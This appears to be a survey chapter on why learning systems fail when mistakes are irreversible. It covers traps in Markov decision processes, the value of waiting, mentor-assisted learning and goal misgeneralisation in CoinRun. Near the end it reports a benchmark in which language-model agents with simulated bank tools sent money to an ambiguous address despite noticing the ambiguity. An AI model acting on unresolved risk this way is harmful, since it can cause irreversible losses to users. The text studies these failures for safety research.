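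### Why trained systems often generalise anyway

All these results concern worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. When it works, some assumption beyond the labelled data has favoured the right rule. People may supply that assumption deliberately, or it may come from the network's design or from earlier training on other data.

For example, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in images of stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a hospital with a different staining protocol. The probability that it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was about 0.998 on the training hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. They then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to re-render every image with the same stain colours, which required no data from the new hospital. The score there rose to 0.984.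 A random colour transformation of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, so the improvement depended on choosing a suitable transformation.

How well a model fits its training data may not show whether its assumptions are right. In one experiment on an artificial repeating function, giving the network a frequency that was 10% too low reduced its error on the training range from 0.008 to 0.004, but increased its error outside that range from 0.008 to 0.258.

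Deliberate edits to training examples can also supply the missing knowledge. If photographs of water birds nearly always show water, the data may not be enough to tell whether the label depends on the bird or the background. Replacing the background while keeping the label shows that the background does not matter. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that such edits can improve accuracy on unusual combinations, but that mistakes in them can be very damaging. In a simulation with noiseless data, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group of cases to zero. The edit changed the essential feature but kept the old label. Standard methods that prevent a model from exactly fitting every example restored some tolerance for such mistakes.

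Extrapolation provably works for some classes of functions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves this for holomorphic functions, even far beyond the training range. These functions are so smooth that their exact values in one small region determine them everywhere. The estimators must be given a rough idea of how far the target inputs extend. Sine and its polynomial are both holomorphic, so smoothness alone does not make extrapolation safe when the data are imprecise.

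The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats any other when every possible function counts equally, but assumptions such as smoothness remove their force. The two-world argument is harder to dismiss because, as Aguilar and colleagues point out, it needs only two candidate functions, and both can be smooth and plausible. Its relevance depends on whether what the developers know excludes one of them. In some cases, they can measure in advance how far the rules that fit their data disagree.

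For systems that pursue goals, researchers know less about which rule training will favour. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the right end may learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether their behaviour there could be predicted from their pipeline. Reliable predictions would help developers exclude some candidate rules, but researchers can check the predictions only in environments where they already know the right behaviour.

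### Labels from deployment, and why they may come too late

The usual remedy is to label some examples from the new conditions. One label is enough in Ben-David and Urner's example, and realistic tasks often need only a modest number. With ten classes, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs at least 57 labelled examples per class from the new conditions before it can return useful sets of possible labels that contain the right one 90% of the time for every class, with 95% confidence. More precise sets need more labels, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number.

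*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail even when the training distribution contains infinitely many different inputs, if none of them reveals a distinction the test depends on. In 300 trials with the sine function, Aguilar and colleagues found that using data from just outside the training range identified the right representation every time, while cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data for checking, did so in 81% of trials.

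The labels also have to be right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules match every training label, but they give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the same engineer labelled that code, the labels would reward predicting the engineer. The paper's theorem covers training methods that don't favour any one of several equally capable systems, and it proves only that such a method may produce a system that predicts the engineer. Real training methods do favour some systems over others, but developers would need to know that they favour one that reports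 whether the code is correct.

If the only way to get a label is to act and see what happens, single-chance deployment leaves developers no opportunity to use that label to correct the system. Suppose they are 99% confident that they are in world A, and they deploy a system that takes the action that is right in A. It will make 1,000 decisions of the same kind, each worth one unit. If they can correct the system after an error, they lose one unit by being wrong about the world, and the expected loss is 0.01 units. If the first error ends the deployment, they lose all 1,000 units by being wrong, and the expected loss is 10 units.

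The training data cannot raise confidence above 99%, because they are equally likely in both worlds and so are not evidence for either. Any further confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as the physics of dyes, or from labels the developers can obtain without risking the deployment.

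## Why trial and error fails when mistakes are irreversible

A learner that can get labels only by acting may still do well if it can make a mistake, see the result and choose differently next time. Whether it can choose again depends on which states of its environment it can still reach after the mistake.

Researchers usually describe such an environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a helicopter. The learner chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. A learner that starts without knowing these probabilities has to discover them as it acts.

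An MDP is *communicating* if, from any state, some policy leads to any other. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) measures how well connected an MDP is by its *diameter*, the expected length of the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. A *multichain* MDP can contain several groups of states that the learner cannot leave once it enters them, and the best long-run reward may differ from group to group. A trap is such a group with a low reward, and it makes the diameter infinite because no route leads out of it.

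Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call the communicating property *ergodicity* and paraphrase it as the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They criticize researchers for treating it as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own. Human pilots know this, so a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter starts by lifting it barely off the ground and setting it down, and for a long time keeps it low enough to land safely by switching it off.

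### Heaven or Hell

The simplest trap problem has two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. In a second possible world the actions are swapped, and the learner has no information about which world it is in. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early version of the problem.

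In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the wrong choice leads to a loss of m over m steps, and the right choice leads to no loss. Choosing at random does not help, because by the two-world argument the expected regret is still at least m/2 in at least one of the worlds. Over 10,000 steps, that is at least 5,000. The average expected regret per step in that world stays at or above one half however long the run.

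Unlike a system whose training stops at deployment, this learner learns from its first reward which world it is in, but it can no longer use the information. If it could choose again at every step, it would lose at most one unit and then choose correctly from then on. Because it cannot reverse its first choice, its maximum loss is m units.

Even a perfect forecast may not be enough, because it helps only if it extends to the point where the consequences of a choice differ. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) considers a learner that can see k steps ahead. It must immediately move to one of two states that it can never leave. One of them starts to give rewards, but only after step k + 1. Both look the same when the learner chooses, so it has a constant chance of losing almost all the reward.

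### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning, the study of learners that act to gain reward, depend on an assumption that makes every mistake recoverable. The most visible such assumption is that the environment periodically resets. If it returns to its starting state every 10 steps, a learner that enters Hell in the first episode loses 10 units and chooses the other action from then on.

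In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested how much learners depend on resets. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table, and they brought the targets steadily closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With resets, it stayed at zero. To check that the task had not simply become harder, they added a shelf within the arm's reach that caught falling objects. Objects left the table just as often, but none was permanently lost.

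In a separate navigation task, methods designed to learn without resets and methods designed to avoid danger also ended up in the trap. One method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings eventually learned to cross the hazard at speed, but it fell into the trap while exploring. A simulator can easily reset itself after a failure, but in a real workshop someone has to put the object back, which is impossible if it has broken.

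Another common assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning that a learner can get from any state to any other. The guarantees then depend on the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that in an environment with S states, A actions and diameter d, the regret a learner must risk over m steps is proportional to √(SAdm). With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps, and ignoring the constant factor, this is about 32,000 if d is 50. If d is 50,000, it is a million, which is all the reward the learner could lose. Being able to recover only very slowly can therefore be as bad as being unable to recover.

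Fruit and colleagues' algorithm works even when the list of states includes some that no policy can reach, and it doesn't have to be told which ones. But they assume that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

In problems where actions do not change the state, a limit on the size of losses keeps mistakes recoverable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a problem without this limit. The learner can take a risky action or decline, and the possible loss from the risky action grows as inputs become less familiar. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, then for some reward functions, any algorithm that always takes the risky action on its first step has infinite expected regret, which no later gain can offset.

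The least obvious way to avoid the problem is to redefine regret. If regret compares the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state, a learner stuck in Hell counts as optimal, because every action there earns nothing. The definition used by Plaut and colleagues also counts the reward lost by entering Hell, so the same learner has a regret of T − 1 over T steps.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defends counting the choice of Hell as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, because it is unfair to put much blame on a single choice made with too little information. This count is reasonable for judging how well the learner reasons, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to deploy the learner, because that person bears the whole loss regardless of who is to blame.

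### Exploring until something breaks

*Asymptotic optimality* is a goal based on this lenient comparison. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines an agent as *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best attainable in every environment of some class, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this holds only on average over time. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the share of steps they take up shrinks to zero. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, notes that every policy is therefore asymptotically optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap.

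Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that strong asymptotic optimality forces an agent to take every recurring risk. They consider all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no resets. They also make a "No Heaven" assumption, that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Their theorem covers any event, though they have in mind the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause the event or lose access to it. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause it with at least some constant probability.

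The proof shows that to be asymptotically optimal, the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose that in one environment it tries some course of action seven times and then never again. Another environment in the class behaves identically up to the seventh try but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the eighth try in the second environment and falls short of the best policy there forever. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward would have no reason to look further. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

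One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The other possible outcome, loss of access, is harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program. An agent might also remove a particular hazard permanently, which would satisfy the theorem without harming anyone. The result is worrying only for environments where danger keeps recurring and no useful agent can end it.

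An agent can also escape the theorem by giving up asymptotic optimality. Inq, one of the agents known to have this property, explores more the more it expects to learn (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). But an agent that weighs the expected benefit of each trial against the reward it could lose may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½. A second action either gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the second action always giving 0 and ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and it values each step's reward at 90% of the previous one's.

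Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and one more try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying it, with about a 1% chance that it is giving up twice the reward forever.

### Why averages hide the risk

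Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps. If its payoff at each step is its chance of surviving that step, its total payoff is 9,900 out of a possible 10,000. But its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To have a 99% chance of surviving them all, it would have to cut the risk to about one in a million per step.

The total can also be the same for learners with very different chances of survival. One learner has a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of its first 100 steps and none afterwards. Another is certain to meet catastrophe at one step and has no risk at any other. Both totals are one unit below the maximum, but the first learner has a 37% chance of surviving and the second has none.

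This is why Plaut and colleagues maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far, so the product is exactly the chance of surviving the whole run, even if the risks at different steps are related. A geometric mean would hide the problem again, since in the first example it is 0.99 however long the run lasts.

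Resets let a learner continue after a failure. With a 1% risk of failure per step and a reset every 50 steps, about 60% of episodes end safely, and the learner can start again after the rest. Without resets, as Shaik and Venkataraman note, long-run survival is impossible if the risk per step stays above some fixed level greater than zero. The learner can survive only if the risk shrinks fast enough, and it has to learn how to reduce the risk without exposing itself to it.

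### Why occasional help is not enough in general

A learner that can ask a mentor for help does not have to try a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. But Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor never causes one.

The proof uses two possible actions and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a range it divides into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk that is zero at the edges and greatest in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the next. The risk changes only gradually with the input, which satisfies the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe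 in a similar one.

Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, and the risk rises or falls by one unit per unit of distance. The wrong action then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fatal in the middle of a section and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average, so no single error is likely to be fatal. But the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the learner guesses wrong on about half of them. The risks from these 450,000 or so errors add up to 11.25, so the chance of survival is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000.

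The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about every one. With a million, each error would carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, and the learner would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it were always wrong.

The learner in this model never observes its payoffs, which is realistic because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, although they may notice some near misses. The theorem holds even if the learner knows all the inputs in advance and how fast the risk can change. The problem is impossible because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues have positive results for policies of limited complexity.

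### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices long before machine-learning researchers did. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area if its future value is uncertain and development cannot be undone. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop now, even if they are not risk-averse.

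Suppose a government can build a dam this year or wait until next year. Building now gains $2 million this year compared with leaving the valley alone. From next year on, the dam will turn out to be worth either $10 million more than the untouched valley or $6 million less, with equal probability. Building now is worth 2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = $4 million on average, so it looks like a good investment.

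If the government will know next year which case is true, it can wait and build only in the good case, which is worth ½ × 10 = $5 million on average. This is better than building now because waiting gives up this year's $2 million but avoids an expected loss of $3 million. Without that information, waiting would be worth only $2 million, the average value of building next year. The $3 million difference is the *option value* of waiting. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it should build at once, collect the $2 million, and remove the dam in the bad case, for an average of $7 million.

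The same reasoning applies to Heaven or Hell if the learner can wait safely. Suppose waiting earns no reward, and a reliable report on which action leads where will arrive after 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, a learner that waits for the report loses 100 units of reward, while one that guesses loses 5,000 on average.

Waiting has no option value if a learner can get information only by acting, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, where declining the risky action reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, declining earns 0, and the risky action either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time. Trying it even once loses 999 in the bad case, and never trying it forgoes 1,000 in the good case. The learner's experience is the same in both cases until it first tries the action,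 so its probability of ever trying is also the same. Its expected regret is therefore about 500 or more in at least one of the cases. Liaw and Plaut conclude that when every input is this unfamiliar, the learner has no choice but to decline every time, which is safe but gives up all the reward in the good case.

### Is every action irreversible?

Irreversibility alone does not prevent learning, since almost every action is irreversible in some respect and learning still happens. A robot cannot get back the last hour, and the learner that reaches Heaven can never leave it.

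An irreversible change is not always harmful. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody can undo and many people want. It calls a multichain process *irrecoverable* only if the best long-run reward differs between the groups of states in which a learner can end up. Sublinear regret is then out of reach because the learner can end up in a group where that reward is lower. A definition of danger based on whether the earlier state can be restored would therefore wrongly include the coffee, but one based on lost value would not.

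How much value a mistake loses depends on how far into the future the goal extends. A repair that takes 1,000 steps loses little if the goal covers the next million steps, but everything if it covers the next 500. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if a learner that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and regain nearly all the future value, with the shortfall vanishing over time. No position in such an environment is much worse than any other, so the thesis can prove, under suitable conditions on how the agent discounts the future, that an agent whose expected shortfall from its current position vanishes also has sublinear regret in the ordinary sense.

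Moldovan and Abbeel observe that in most environments a very unlucky run of events could break the system, so a learner that had to be certain it could return to its starting point would be allowed to do almost nothing. They instead require that the learner could return with at least a chosen probability if someone recalled it.

A return route helps only if the learner can find it. In one example, Moldovan and Abbeel count the outward journey as unsafe even though a return route certainly exists, because it is equally likely to be either of two paths and the learner does not know which.

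Waiting can also be irreversible. A patient may deteriorate while doctors wait for a test result, and an opportunity may expire. If the government could build its dam only this year, waiting would mean never building it. Waiting would then be worth nothing, compared with $4 million for building now.

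## Learning with help, fallbacks and cautious exploration

If a learner cannot undo its mistakes, it needs a way to find out which actions are fatal without trying them. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make this possible into three families: every error is recoverable, the learner knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or it can get help from outside. Resets, communicating environments and lenient definitions of regret belong to the first family, so they don't help with single-chance deployment, where a mistake can be final.

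### Knowing the danger in advance

The simplest kind of prior knowledge is a complete list of the actions that cause catastrophe. A learner with this list doesn't need to learn anything more about safety, but its designers have to get the list right. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares fixed prohibitions with learning from human judgements. A prohibition guarantees that an agent never takes a particular action, but the agent can't use evidence to correct a mistaken rule. An agent that learns can revise its behaviour, but it may do the wrong thing in the meantime. When designers are unsure which action people will reward, neither approach guarantees survival in every environment. The choice depends on how bad a violation would be and how confident the designers are in the rule.

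A less demanding assumption is that the learner knows one safe policy and can fall back on it. According to Liaw and Plaut, most work of this kind also assumes that the damage from any one step is limited and that the safe policy stays within the safety limit by a known margin. Suppose a learner may cause at most 1 unit of damage per step on average, its safe policy causes 0.8, and no other action causes more than 10.8. The learner can then experiment on 2% of steps without exceeding the limit. If one action could cause 20,000 units of damage, the learner could experiment on only about one step in 100,000, and if the damage had no limit, it could not safely experiment at all.

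*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) argues that prior knowledge is not a strong assumption in itself, because people already have it for any task that a person can do. But this knowledge is hard to transfer to the algorithm, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. Kosoy therefore has the learner consult a person while it learns. Constant supervision would be even safer, but Plaut points out that people may be too few and too slow to check every action, and that an AI supervisor could also fail under distribution shift.

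### Local generalisation

A learner that asks for help only occasionally must decide when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer what the mentor showed it in one state to similar states, and they call this *local generalisation*. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a there. The assumption is that, for some constant L and all states s and s′,

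|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the learner, in state s, copies what the mentor did in s′. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two states. If L is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action lowers the chance of survival by at most one percentage point.

The distance need not be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an encoding that treats size as a single number. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The learner must be able to measure how far a new state is from those it has asked about, but it does not need to know L or the encoding. In their model, avoiding catastrophe is impossible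 without the assumption, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the states are not chosen adversarially.

### How the learner decides when to ask

The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learner and asks for help in unfamiliar states. It starts with a list of candidate policies, at least one of which closely matches the mentor's, and gives them equal weight. In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, each step proceeds as follows:

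1. The learner observes the state and draws a proposed action. The probability of each action is the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It searches its memory for states in which the mentor took that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state and action in memory.
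4. If the distance is at most ε, it takes the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of all steps, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen wrongly.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner's memory is empty at the first step, so it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and reaches Heaven. Later it acts alone more often, but a state close to many past ones still counts as unfamiliar if, in all of them, the mentor chose a different action from the one the learner is considering.

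The learner departs from the mentor's action only if the mentor took the proposed action in some state within ε of the current one. By local generalisation, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. If the learner makes R mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most LεR.

### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof links this algorithm to ordinary online learning by three *reductions*, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

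**Learning from occasional answers.** Suppose a standard learner makes at most R(k) mistakes over k steps when it sees the right answer after every step. If it instead sees the answers only on a random sample of about k steps out of T, it makes at most (T/k)R(k) mistakes on average over the T steps. For example, a learner that makes at most 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps with full feedback makes at most 1,000 mistakes on average in 100,000 steps if it sees 1% of the answers.

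**Avoiding catastrophe.** The distance test limits the harm from each of those mistakes. A smaller ε reduces the harm further but requires more questions, because the learner has to cover the space of states more finely. In n dimensions, the number of extra questions grows as 1/εⁿ.

**Earning reward.** An algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every pattern of risk allowed by local generalisation also stays close to the mentor's course, because the proof can count any departure into worse states as the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues split regret into a part due to being in worse states than the mentor and a part due to taking worse actions there. Together these are at most T + 1 times the added risk of catastrophe. (Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not ensure high reward there, since a learner could do so by doing nothing useful.)

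Under the resulting theorem, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^(1 − 1/(2n + 2)), which is sublinear even though the environment may contain traps, has infinitely many states and never resets.

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each state, L is 1 and the run lasts 100 million steps. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the learner asks about a million random questions and makes about 100 mistakes. With ε at 0.0001, these mistakes add about 1% to the risk of catastrophe, and regret is at most about a million units out of 100 million. In ten dimensions, by the same formula, the run would have to last about 10⁴⁴ steps for the learner to ask questions on only 1% of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly improve them.

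The theorem also limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The policy must come from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite *VC dimension*, a less strict measure of how many different ways the class can assign actions to states. If only the VC dimension is finite, no set of states may be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some baseline distribution, so an adversary cannot keep picking the single hardest state. These conditions exclude the patternless mentor used in the proof that occasional help is not enough in general. As stated, the algorithm also needs to know T in advance, because the threshold and the number of questions depend on it. The added risk goes to zero across a series of longer and longer runs, each with its own settings, rather than over the course of any one run.

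### Help in environments with finitely many states

Two earlier works proved regret bounds for learners that get help in environments with traps, but both assumed a finite number of states. Over a long enough run, such a learner can ask about every state. A real robot will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it needs some way to measure how similar states are.

Kosoy's learner considers a finite number of hypotheses about how the environment works and how its adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a short interval, letting the adviser act whenever the next action might be unsafe. Kosoy assumes that the adviser takes only safe actions, so an action counts as safe if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser sometimes takes it in the current state. The adviser must also have some minimum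 chance of taking the best action. An adviser that picks randomly among safe actions can therefore be good enough, and the learner can end up performing far better than its adviser. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner's performance approaches the mentor's.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner can specify a policy and request a *rollout*, a record of what happens when that policy runs from the current state, without entering the dangerous states itself. Without a simulator, however, someone has to run the policy in the real environment, where it could still be fatal.

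The table compares the bounds, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. T is the length of the run, except in Kosoy's bound, where it is the effective planning horizon of a learner that discounts future rewards.

| Work | Form of help | States | Regret | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Adviser takes over for a step | Finite | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) steps |
| Maillard and colleagues | Rollouts of a chosen policy | Finite | √T | log T transitions |
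| Plaut and colleagues | Mentor shows an action | Infinite, n dimensions | T^(1 − 1/(2n + 2)) | T^(1 − 1/(2n + 2)) questions |

With a horizon of 100 million, Kosoy's formula gives only about 100 delegated steps. But the omitted factor grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with 100 hypotheses the number of steps is at least 1,000 times larger. The learner must also calculate the probability of every hypothesis, which is impractical for complex environments. The bound of Maillard and colleagues includes a factor for how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues note that this makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in the worst case.

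### Exploring without a mentor

If nobody can answer questions, a learner may still be able to decline risky actions. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the risky action is to *commit*, or follow a policy already learned from training data. Committing earns at most 1, while declining, or *abstaining*, earns 0. The learner can succeed only if some inputs are close enough to the training data to try.

A single point, the origin, represents fully familiar inputs. Committing there earns a positive reward, which can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from the origin. This assumption gives the learner a region in which mistakes are tolerable. For example, at a distance of 10 with L = 1, committing cannot lose more than 10 units.

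The algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small boxes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits in each box until the results show that committing there loses reward, then abstains in that box permanently. For a run of a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 a mistake loses at most about 14 units of reward, plus a small amount that depends on the size of the boxes. For a trillion steps, the radius is about 27.6. The region is wider for longer planned runs, which can absorb larger losses, but it does not widen during a run as evidence comes in. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future algorithms could expand the region around boxes that turn out to be good.

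They prove that regret is sublinear if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. With n-dimensional inputs, the bound is of order

T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) (ln T)^(n + 1) + T p(T)

where p(T) is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The last term is the price of abstaining. If 7% of inputs lie outside the region in a run of a million steps, the learner may give up 70,000 units of reward by declining them all. The other term is large too. With one-dimensional inputs and a constant factor of 1, it is smaller than T only for runs of more than about 25 million steps. The algorithm may do better than this upper bound, but the theorem promises little for short runs.

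The learner in this model also continues after every mistake. Liaw and Plaut point out that an error is irreparable only for a fixed run length T, since a long enough run could make up any finite loss. The model therefore does not fit a crash that ends the run, for which they suggest trap states as a better model.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

The theorems assume that a learner can recognise an unfamiliar state. Experiments with the game CoinRun show that this can be difficult. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), some agents had learned to run to the right wall instead of collecting the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, they still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies skilfully.

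More varied training can show an agent in advance which goal is right. The failure became less common as Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a larger share of training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does not require developers to know in advance which levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but it assumes that they can train on such levels, with a reliable reward, once they have identified them. The paper suggests that other assumptions may be necessary if no such level is available before deployment, and refers to work on asking for help.

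*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that has the wrong goal but can ask an expert agent for its next action. The agent asked when it was unusually unsure what to do, for example when the probability it gave its preferred action was lower than in 80% of the training cases. Rules based on this uncertainty always improved the score, even when the agent asked very rarely. However, the agent sometimes began asking repeatedly only after it had made the mistake, which, as Trinh and colleagues observe, defeats the purpose of asking.

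In a later study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut describes, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to find.

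Asking for help at random works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level. If the agent asks at a rate of 0.5% per step, its chance of asking at least once is 22% in a level that takes 50 steps and 92% in one that takes 500. This rule is useful only because running to the wall does no harm. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would not have the extra time in which to ask. Plaut proposes making the wall deadly as a future experiment.

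In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when an object has fallen off the table. Their method needed less training data and fewer human interventions than existing methods. But the robot asks for help after it has entered such a state, so someone must still be able to put the object back.

### Letting language models quit

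In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested whether AI agents would use a fallback if they had one. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, and the team set up the simulator to make failures likely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

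In one task, a user asks an agent to withdraw all of their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With ordinary instructions, the agent assumed the first was right and sent the money. When told only that it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. When told it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information, it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

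Across the models, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 points on average and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The models' responses varied widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the detailed instructions, and its safety score fell slightly.

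Even with the detailed instructions, the average safety score rose only from 0.78 to about 1.18. A score of 1 means the agent's actions were likely to cause mild harm or might cause severe harm, so much of the danger remained. Plaut notes that the experiment used only one set of tasks and does not separate the effect of quitting from that of telling a model to be careful. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may respond differently. Still, the result shows that some models could recognise many risky situations but acted anyway unless firmly instructed to stop.

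### When there is only one attempt

Single-chance deployment puts more weight on the assumptions behind each remedy, because developers may discover that one is false only when the system fails.

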